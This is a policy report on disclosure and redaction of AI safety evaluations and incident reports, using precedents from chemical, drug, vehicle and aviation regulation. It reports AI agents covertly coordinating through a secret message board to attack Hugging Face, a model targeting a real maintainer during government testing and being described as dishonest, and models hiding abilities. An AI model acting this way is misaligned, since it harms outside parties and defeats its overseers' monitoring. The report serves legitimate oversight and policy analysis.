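The manufacturers had one strong objection. A competitor could use their studies, which had cost millions of dollars, to register the same pesticide in another country. Congress therefore barred EPA from knowingly giving the data to companies that make or sell pesticides abroad. Anyone who wants to read a study must promise not to pass it to such a company, and EPA tells the manufacturer who has asked. This protects the manufacturer's investment, but a researcher who posted a full study online would probably break the promise. A similar restriction might suit detailed methods for testing AI, but it would be excessive for an overall score, which no rival can use to get a model approved.

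### Making companies prove their claims

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers industrial chemicals. Like the pesticide law, it does not protect health and safety studies from disclosure, but for 40 years companies could keep the chemical's name secret with little risk that anyone would object. Without the name, a study showing that a substance causes tumours does not help people avoid it.

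Companies used this freedom more and more. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, reports that about 70% of notices for new chemicals withheld the chemical's identity between 1979 and 1982, and that 92% did by 1990. EDF thinks companies learned that unjustified claims had no consequences. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that about 95% of notices contained some information that the company called confidential. EPA challenged few of these claims because checking them took too much time and money. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* concluded in 2013 that, as a result, nobody knew how many were justified.

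Under the 2016 reform, a company must normally substantiate a confidentiality claim when it makes it, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. EPA has 90 days to review every claim about the identity of a chemical on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. The table compares the results reported there with those EPA had published six months earlier.

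| Outcome of EPA's review | June 2016 to October 2024 | June 2016 to April 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims approved | 6,333 | 6,483 | 150 |
| All claims denied | 2,846 | 3,042 | 196 |
| Some approved, some denied | 1,050 | 1,168 | 118 |
| Share of cases that failed at least partly | 38% | 39% | 68% |

A claim can fail because the company did not send its reasons, so these figures do not prove that 39% of the information was harmless to disclose. But a company that would lose a lot from disclosure has a strong incentive to send its reasons. Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. The 68% in the last column comes from only 464 decisions, and EPA sometimes corrects old figures, so it may not indicate a trend.

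EPA has struggled to meet the 90-day limit. Subtracting the finished cases from the total leaves about 7,500 undecided, and new cases arrived faster than the agency finished old ones during those six months. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, so a regulator would have far fewer documents to review and could probably check every redaction instead of a sample.

The first ten-year confidentiality claims under TSCA expired in June 2026. Boucher (2026), in *EPA Prepares For TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns And Litigation*, expects the expiry dates to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. EPA gives companies at least 60 days' notice, and they must request an extension at least 30 days before a claim expires. The agency also publishes a list of expiring claims, but the list identifies them by case number, not by company (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Releases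 First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims*), so the public cannot easily see which companies are about to lose protection. A ten-year term would be far too long for AI, because developers replace their top models within months.

Some companies are resisting disclosure. In a lawsuit by EDF, a judge ordered EPA to produce about 84 unredacted notices by 23 March 2026, with restrictions on their use. Arkema, a chemical company, sued to stop the release of its own notices, and EPA missed the deadline and asked for a delay. Other companies worry about the paperwork and about missing a notice because it was sent to a former employee. These procedural concerns are reasonable, but they do not justify letting companies keep information secret without having to defend the secrecy.

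Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that represents chemical companies, also objects to the EPA's practice of publishing full safety studies. It points out that companies spend millions on this research and that the Toxic Substances Control Act only says it "does not prohibit" disclosure. The pesticide law says that test data "shall be available". An AI law should also say "shall", because an agency that is only allowed to publish can decide not to.

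Another sentence in TSCA worth copying forbids EPA to cite FOIA's Exemption 3 when defending a refusal to disclose information under the act's main secrecy clause. EPA must therefore satisfy Exemption 4, because showing that Congress passed a secrecy clause is not enough.

### Glyphosate and the meaning of "emissions"

EU Regulation 1367/2006 gives information on "emissions into the environment" a similar status. The law presumes that the public interest in such information overrides commercial interests. Requesters therefore do not have to prove an overriding interest, which the requesters in *Breyer* and the 2025 vaccine case failed to do. The rule does not affect the public security exemption.

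The regulation did not define "emissions", and the courts took years to settle its meaning. Greenpeace and the Pesticide Action Network asked the Commission for a German assessment of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. The Commission withheld details of glyphosate's impurities and composition to protect the manufacturers, and argued that "emissions" covered only releases from factories and similar installations. The Court of Justice disagreed in November 2016, holding that emissions include pesticides sprayed on fields and that people must be able to check whether the official assessment of those releases is correct.

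But the Court also held that information with only some link to emissions does not qualify. When the case returned to the General Court, the environmental groups lost on this point. The judges ruled in 2018 that the withheld details concerned the pure active substance, which manufacturers mix into a product before anyone sprays it.

Two rulings in March 2019 favoured disclosure. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, relying partly on unpublished studies by manufacturers. *Hautala v EFSA* concerned a request by four members of the European Parliament for the sections of the cancer studies that described the methods and discussed the results. EFSA refused, arguing that the raw data it had released was enough. The General Court annulled the refusal because the public has an interest in understanding how a pesticide could affect the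 environment, as well as in knowing how much of it farmers use. *Tweedale v EFSA*, on toxicity studies, had the same outcome.

Together, these rulings let companies keep secret how a product is made, but not the tests of what it does. The same distinction would work well for AI evaluations. *Hautala* is especially helpful because it covers test methods, which readers need to judge a score.

In April 2019 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, put 107 glyphosate safety studies online. The EU then changed the law, and since March 2021 EFSA has had to publish the studies that companies submit with new applications, usually without a request. A company can ask for confidentiality only for items on a short list, such as the manufacturing process, and must give verifiable reasons. It took 13 years and several lawsuits to establish what the 2006 rule meant for cancer studies. A list of the documents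 and sections that must be public would have avoided much of this delay.

### Clinical trial reports

Drug companies send regulators a full report on each clinical trial, often thousands of pages long, while a journal article about the same trial may be ten pages. In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the reports on two anti-obesity drugs. EMA refused, citing commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's staff inspected the reports and found nothing that deserved protection on those grounds. In 2010 EMA released them and began to grant similar requests.

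Access to full trial reports has changed what doctors know about some drugs. Governments had stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu partly because they believed it kept patients out of hospital. After years of requests, independent reviewers obtained the full reports for Tamiflu from EMA and the manufacturer, Roche, and concluded in 2014 that there was no good evidence for that belief.

In response, AbbVie and InterMune sued EMA in 2013 and won temporary orders against disclosure, and the main European and American trade associations promised to share trial data with qualified researchers on request. That promise would have let companies decide who saw the data. EMA instead adopted a policy in 2014 of publishing the reports on new medicines without waiting for requests, and the first appeared in 2016. In the first year it published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. EMA rejected most of the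 redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and about 0.01% of the pages had commercial redactions.

PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health also took their objections to the Court of Justice, PTC over a trial report on a muscular dystrophy drug and MSD over toxicity studies of a flea treatment for dogs. They argued that a general presumption of confidentiality should cover such documents. The Court's adviser agreed, but the judges dismissed both appeals in January 2020. They held that an institution may rely on a general presumption but does not have to, and that a company must explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm it.

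These rulings helped the public because EMA wanted to disclose. They do not stop a reluctant institution from invoking a presumption where the courts have recognised one, as the Commission tried to do with X's risk report. The publication policy had a similar weakness. EMA had adopted it voluntarily, so it could suspend most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. EMA did not resume publication until September 2023, except for reports on COVID-19 products.

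Vanessa's Law, a Canadian statute, is named after Vanessa Young, a 15-year-old who died in 2000 while taking a stomach drug. Since 2014, it has let the health minister disclose a company's confidential information without the company's consent to anyone who works to protect public health, if the disclosure serves that purpose. Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, asked for trial reports on flu drugs and human papillomavirus vaccines. Health Canada agreed to provide them only if he signed a confidentiality agreement, and he refused.

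In *Doshi v. Canada* (2018), the Federal Court ruled for Doshi. Justice Sébastien Grammond found it unreasonable to demand confidentiality from every researcher, because Parliament had passed the law to make drug information more transparent. Doshi could publish what he found, but other researchers still had to apply individually and persuade the department that they qualified.

Regulations that took effect in 2019 removed this obstacle for most reports. Once Health Canada has decided whether to approve a drug, the clinical information in the application is no longer confidential business information. The exceptions are data that the company did not use to support the application, and tests and methods that only that company uses. Tying the end of confidentiality to an event suits a fast-moving industry better than setting an expiry date. An AI law could similarly end commercial confidentiality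 for evaluation results on the day the developer releases the model.

### Chemical accident plans

Congress has also restricted access to safety information that it had made public. In 1990 it required plants that hold dangerous chemicals to write accident plans. Each plan had to include worst-case scenarios showing how far a toxic cloud might spread and how many people lived within that distance. The law made the plans public, and the EPA intended to put them online in 1999. The FBI warned that terrorists could use a national database to search for the deadliest targets.

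In August 1999 Congress exempted the scenarios from FOIA for a year and told officials to weigh the danger of posting them online against the benefits of public access. The resulting rule created at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors must show identification and can take notes but not copies. Each person can read the scenarios for ten plants a month, plus those near their home or workplace. At ten a month, one person would need 125 years to read the scenarios for all of the roughly 15,000 plants that filed plans.

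The limit is a sensible response to the FBI's concern about people comparing thousands of plants. Residents can still learn whether a chlorine leak would reach their street, but researchers and journalists cannot compare plants. However, Congress restricted only the dangerous part of the plans. The accident histories remained available under FOIA, and in 2023 the Data Liberation Project, a journalism initiative, published a database of them.

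Reading rooms could help protect a set of AI evaluation scores that is dangerous only in combination. But they would do little to protect a single dangerous fact, such as a method of getting around a filter, because a visitor could remember it.

### Device malfunctions and car crashes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept millions of reports from the public without having to defend an exemption for each one. From the late 1990s it let some medical device makers send summaries of malfunctions to an internal database instead of filing individual reports in the public one. The FDA wanted to spare staff from reading repetitive reports about well-known problems, but doctors who checked the public database did not know how much was missing.

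In March 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the internal one had nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme and released about 5.7 million reports in June 2019. It has since tightened its rules on staplers. Officials who publish only annual statistics on AI incidents could mislead people in the same way by leaving out whole categories without saying so.

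In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) uses the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* ruling to support disclosure. Under that ruling, confidentiality may depend on a promise of privacy, so NHTSA tells companies in advance that it will publish almost every field of the report and is making no such promise. An AI regulator could use nearly the same text.

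But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* allows companies to claim confidentiality for the three fields that best explain a crash: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Under the order, once a company files a proper request, the information stays confidential until the agency's chief counsel decides, so a slow review withholds it just as a successful claim would.

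Two senators wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts these details, and asked NHTSA why it allows this (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). According to the news site Electrek, 99.9% of Tesla's crash reports contain such redactions. In one fatal crash, according to the public record, a Model 3 was travelling at 104 mph on a street with its driver-assistance system on. Tesla redacted the narrative, the software version and whether the system was meant for that road. In a separate request to NHTSA, Tesla asked for confidential treatment "in perpetuity".

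Tesla's driverless taxi service is an unusual test of such claims because the company later withdrew them. It had argued that competitors could use its crash narratives to judge its progress and that disclosure would harm it financially. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that in 2026 Tesla refiled all 17 narratives without redactions. Each is a few sentences long. Several describe other drivers running into a stationary Tesla. In two, a remote operator took control and drove into a fence or a barricade, and in others the car hit a chain, a trailer hitch or a pole. It is hard to see what a rival could copy from this, and Waymo, Zoox and other operators had published more detailed accounts all along. Secrecy may even have hurt Tesla, since many of the crashes were not its fault.

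Tesla still redacts the reports on its customers' cars, so journalists have had to match them to local news stories one by one (Electrek, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two of the crashes involved cars standing still in live traffic lanes, and that Tesla redacted the reasons. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the investigation had identified three more deadly crashes by November. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026), Consumer Reports accepts that some technical specifications deserve protection but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

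A company can also win because nobody opposes it. In 2021 Waymo applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for a permit to deploy its self-driving cars, and marked much of the application confidential. Someone requested the application and challenged some of the redactions. The department told Waymo it would release everything unless a court stopped it, and Waymo sued in January 2022.

In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (Sacramento County Superior Court, 2022), the department did not oppose an injunction and the requester never appeared. The judge had detailed statements from Waymo and nothing from the other side, so she granted the injunction. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) calls the requester's absence a key factor. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the passages were trade secrets. A law on AI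 evaluations could prevent a repeat by requiring the regulator to defend its decision to publish.

### Confidentiality and candour

Companies often argue that they will report more incidents, and more frankly, if the reports stay confidential. Aviation offers the best evidence for this. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

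The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

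A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment. In the first year the number of reports rose from about 15 to 980. The increase is good evidence that fear had kept people quiet. But Denmark changed several things at once, so the figures don't separate the effect of confidentiality from that of immunity. A controller who might lose a licence probably cares more about immunity.

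NASA's system does not cover aviation accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates those and publishes its evidence and conclusions, so a company cannot keep the cause of a crash secret to avoid embarrassment. The law encourages cooperation through narrower protections. For instance, nobody can use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, and the board publishes relevant transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the audio.

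| | NASA's reporting system | NTSB investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Near misses, errors and hazards | Accidents and some serious incidents |
| Source of the information | Volunteers, mostly individuals | Investigators with legal powers |
| What the public sees | Reports without names | Named airline, evidence and probable cause |
| Protection for those involved | Confidentiality and limits on punishment | Limits on use in court |

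The American AI laws put the most serious events into the confidential category. If a model helped someone kill 50 people, the developer's report would be exempt from public records requests, while a report on an airline crash that killed as many would be on the NTSB's website. The aviation precedent supports confidentiality for an engineer who reports a colleague's mistake or a near miss, but much less so for a company legally required to report a disaster.

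The crash reports on automated driving also count against the candour argument. Most operators of driverless cars wrote detailed narratives even though they knew NHTSA would publish them. They may have left out embarrassing facts, and the public has no way to check. But a confidential report can omit the same facts, and fewer people can notice the omission.

Independent investigations sometimes reveal what companies have failed to report. Consumer Reports cites an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators called a month after it happened. Ford's data collection was not designed to detect crashes for NHTSA. Confidentiality would not have fixed this, because a company cannot report an incident it does not know about. Frontier developers could have the same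 problem if they do not monitor how people use their models.

Officials can also stretch promises of confidentiality too far. NASA surveyed thousands of pilots about safety problems in the early 2000s, and in 2007 it refused to give the results to the Associated Press, saying that disclosure could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt them commercially. After members of Congress objected, NASA released a redacted version on the last day of the year. It had good reason to protect the pilots' identities, but its promise to the pilots did not cover the airlines' reputation.

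### Where AI differs

Toxicologists and drug researchers have mostly agreed on how to run their tests. After the fraud at Industrial Bio-Test, American agencies adopted rules on laboratory practice, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published standard methods for testing chemicals since 1981. A specialist who reads that a two-year rat study found no tumours knows roughly what the laboratory did. AI developers have no similar standards for testing most of the dangerous capabilities. A model's score can change a lot with the prompts, tools and time it gets, so a law that required only "results" could produce scores that nobody can compare.

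The lack of standards also makes it harder to copy other countries' exceptions. Canada's exception for methods that only one company uses is fairly harmless for drugs, because most trials use established methods. Many AI developers write their own tests, so the same exception could cover most of an evaluation report. Legislators would have to require a basic description of every test, including unique ones, while keeping the questions confidential. They should expect to update the list of required details more often than EPA has had to update its definition of emission data.

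The second difference is that some AI results are dangerous in themselves. A study of whether glyphosate causes cancer is of little use to a poisoner, while a model's best answers on a virology test could contain instructions for making a pathogen more harmful. The laws that bar secrecy claims over safety data have had to deal with little material of this kind. Their record is strong evidence that companies exaggerate commercial harm, but weak evidence about whether claims of danger to the public are exaggerated.

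The closest precedent on security is the law on chemical accident plans, but the concern there was what terrorists might do with a complete list of targets, while an AI developer may have to protect a single paragraph. EPA could also change access to the worst-case scenarios as the threat changed, but nobody can withdraw a laboratory protocol once people have downloaded it. For that material, a better comparison is the pesticide law, which protects manufacturing processes but leaves the purpose, method and results of safety tests open to disclosure.

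## What AI developers and governments have published so far

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so there is almost a year of evidence on what frontier developers publish when the law lets them decide on their own redactions. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reviewed the law in November in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues call it a critical first step, but they think California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents. The group knows the system well but has a stake in it, because one of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports,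 and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

AI companies have disclosed a good deal so far, but governments have done little checking in public. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, and it may not reflect how Google, Meta or SpaceXAI behave.

### Two sets of promises

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two safety documents. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, which can go beyond what the law requires. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

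SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. A company can therefore keep its promises in that framework modest and put more ambitious ones in a separate, voluntary document. Allowing this is reasonable, because a company would promise less if it could be fined for missing any promise. But outsiders then have to work out which document is legally binding before they can tell whether a developer has broken the law.

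### Missing results that nobody redacted

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's new framework commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tier for any of the four dangers.

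OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project points out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI did not cite trade secrets or security in its replies to the reporters. It had not redacted anything, so the duty to explain redactions did not apply, and a reader unfamiliar with the framework would not have noticed that anything was missing. A tier is a number from one to three, so disclosing it would do little to help an attacker or a competitor.

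The accusation looks fairly strong. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but did not publish them, it probably left out results that a transparency report must include, judging from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). If it never assigned them, it did not follow its framework. OpenAI might answer that the four dangers come from the EU's code, and that it gave the tiers to the EU's AI Office in confidence. That answer would work better for harmful manipulation than for loss of control, because California's definition of catastrophic risk clearly covers only loss of control.

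An earlier dispute concerned the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework required special safeguards at that level, to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In the model's system card, the company said it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the original wording was clear.

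In effect, OpenAI openly used a system card to settle what its framework meant. SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but a company can say that it is only clarifying its framework. *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure the framework changes that developers don't disclose.

The Codex dispute also shows a limit on what any redaction rule can achieve. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and admitted that it had no definitive test. An order to release everything would not have produced a definitive result, because none existed. An unredacted system card can still lack results from tests the developer never ran, or doubts that someone raised in a meeting but nobody wrote down.

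Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more informative than OpenAI's cards without tiers because it reports scores alongside thresholds. Anthropic's known redactions are mainly in its risk reports. Commercial sensitivity, one of the two reasons it gave for redactions in 2025, would not justify cutting the same text from a document that SB 53 requires.

There seems to be no public count of redactions under SB 53. Even a count would be easy to misread, because a developer that writes vaguely has nothing to redact. For example, AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging, has no trade-secret exemption, but leaving it out did not help readers much because companies could protect their secrets by writing in general terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all posted the summary the law requires. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's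 as a short document with statements such as that the company also uses synthetic (computer-generated) data. Google's brief statement covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

### Enforcement in California

In February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny that his office was investigating the Codex complaint. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public since.

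California has acted over a different matter, the intrusion by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He announced a lawsuit on 16 November. The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also applies to conduct that breaks other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because it is unclear whether SB 53 covers an intrusion in which nobody was hurt.

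Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. This is only an allegation, but if a company can delay answering a subpoena about an intrusion that made national news, officials may struggle to get the text behind a routine redaction.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face

The public learned about the July intrusion in stages. By the end of the month, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account and OpenAI had published seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On 5 August, OpenAI told a security conference that its agents, copies of its models working on their own, had coordinated through a secret message board.

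OpenAI also corrected its incident page to add that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and to say that its Astra model was not involved. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are a strength as long as the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew and when. A regulator could easily require dated corrections, which would let companies report an incident before they fully understood it.

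OpenAI published its full 37-page report on 26 August, about six weeks after the intrusion. The company admitted missing several warning signs, some of them weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, and set out a plan covering network security, monitoring, training and incident response.

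On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, rather than the one or two that earlier accounts had suggested, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

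OpenAI limited the outside analysis to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The choice is defensible because many of the key events took place then, but it left out the earlier weeks, when OpenAI's staff had missed warnings. Readers must rely on OpenAI's own account of how many warnings there were and who saw them.

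No AI law seems to have required OpenAI to publish any of this. The models were experimental versions in internal testing, so no transparency report was due. Any incident report OpenAI filed with California is exempt from records requests, and the company may not have had to file one. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would have to fit the part of the definition about models that deceive their developers. The incident may appear in California's first annual anonymized summary, which Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) expects the Office of Emergency Services to publish, but anonymity would do little to conceal the company because the whole industry knows which one it was.

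*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose four kinds of information about models they use internally: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, how it keeps them safe and who is responsible for them. If OpenAI had published this kind of information before July, outsiders could at least have asked why its experimental models lacked the guardrails on its products.

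### The British institute's own incident

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an account of an incident in its own testing that July. The institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had targeted a real software project and its maintainer, and that no harm had resulted. It then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

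In January, ministers had refused to say which companies' newest models the institute could test. But in this case the institute named the model and published unflattering results about it, although it depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access. That weakens the argument that a government tester must stay silent to keep developers cooperating. The case is exceptional, though, because the institute was also explaining its own mistake, and its routine results may still stay private.

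| Publisher | Role in the incident | Time until publication | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Victim | 2 to 3 weeks | First detailed account |
| OpenAI | Developer | About 6 weeks | Missed warnings and a plan to fix the causes |
| METR and Redwood Research | Reviewers invited by OpenAI | About 6 weeks | The number of agents involved |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tester | About 3 months | Results of replaying the scenario |

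Both incidents affected people outside the organisation running the test, who could have reported them if the organisation had not. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. An incident that stays inside a company's own network has no outside witnesses, so outsiders can't tell how many there have been, and the company may have missed some too.

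### Withholding the cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not name the affected systems and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

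The case for secrecy is much stronger here than in most of the cases that have reached the courts, because people all over the world rely on the affected systems and a published attack method cannot be withdrawn. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which threatened systems in use. In practice, the company applied something like a harm test, publishing the July findings in detail and withholding the later ones.

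The reason for hiding the dates is less obvious. They might help an attacker estimate how capable a model has to be to find the weaknesses. But the companies say they reported their findings "promptly", and outsiders can't check that without the dates. The government could confirm how many days passed between discovery and report without revealing either date.

Partial disclosure can also cause alarm. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. One clear statement at the start would probably have caused less alarm. Saying nothing would have given banks and hospitals less reason to hurry, while Anthropic and OpenAI were bringing forward the replacement of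 their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser defended careful disclosure the day before the joint statement (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that researchers should hold back discoveries that threaten systems in use while others assess and fix the problem, but she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became trustworthy through decades of open study and attempted attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Still, two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that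 a third could do the same.

If she is right, secrecy only gains time, and it should last about as long as it takes to replace the vulnerable systems. Replacing them could take years, and some secrecy might be justified even afterward, because a thief who has stored encrypted messages could read them later. But the joint statement gives no date or condition for publishing the rest. A researcher could ask the National Security Agency for the companies' reports, but Exemption 1 would probably cover them if the agency has classified them.

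## Third-party verification of evaluations that stay secret

Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the cryptographic weaknesses promptly, but they have not published the dates that would prove it. A third-party verifier is an outside body that sees confidential material and reports publicly on whether a developer's claims are true. It could confirm this claim from the dates without revealing them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot share all the information behind them, because some of it could help attackers or competitors.

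The public then gets the verifier's judgement instead of the evidence. How much to trust that judgement depends on what the verifier saw and whether the developer could stop it from publishing unfavourable findings.

### What each level of access can support

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outsiders who test a model for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

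| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers, including from versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; the developer's assertions about its own tests | "The model can do this"; obvious flaws in safeguards | Finding no danger proves little |
| 2 | Further training of the model on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities behind each answer; a detailed account of the developer's test methods | A more reliable upper limit on what the model can do; targeted tests of safeguards | No transcripts to compare with the developer's reported results |
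| 3 | The model's internal workings; full internal test reports and transcripts | Whether the developer's reported results are right; whether the model hides abilities | The most damage if something leaks |

At the first level, a single success shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a hundred failures may only mean that the evaluator asked in the wrong way. A verifier with first-level access therefore deserves more trust when it reports a danger than when it reports none. Further training makes failures stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a model that could do the task would probably succeed after practising similar ones.

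Developers sometimes offer a bare assurance instead of access. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is better than nothing, since OpenAI would be embarrassed if the statement were found to be false, but METR was only passing on OpenAI's word.

The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues make that the minimum at every level. With less time, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. When their paper appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator seemed to have had more than 20 days, or to have tried the third level on a model whose weights were private.

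Deeper access has dangers. An evaluator can use answer probabilities to work out a model's size, and one who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Verifiers are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Charnock and colleagues think developers can already offer the second level of access safely by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting what each evaluator can open and recording what evaluators do.

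The three levels mainly concern a model, but some of the most important claims concern the company using it, such as the claim that its monitoring covers all its internal agents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to work inside developers with employee-level access. It would gain work from such a rule, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument, since the models involved were experimental versions that no customer had used.

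### METR inside Anthropic

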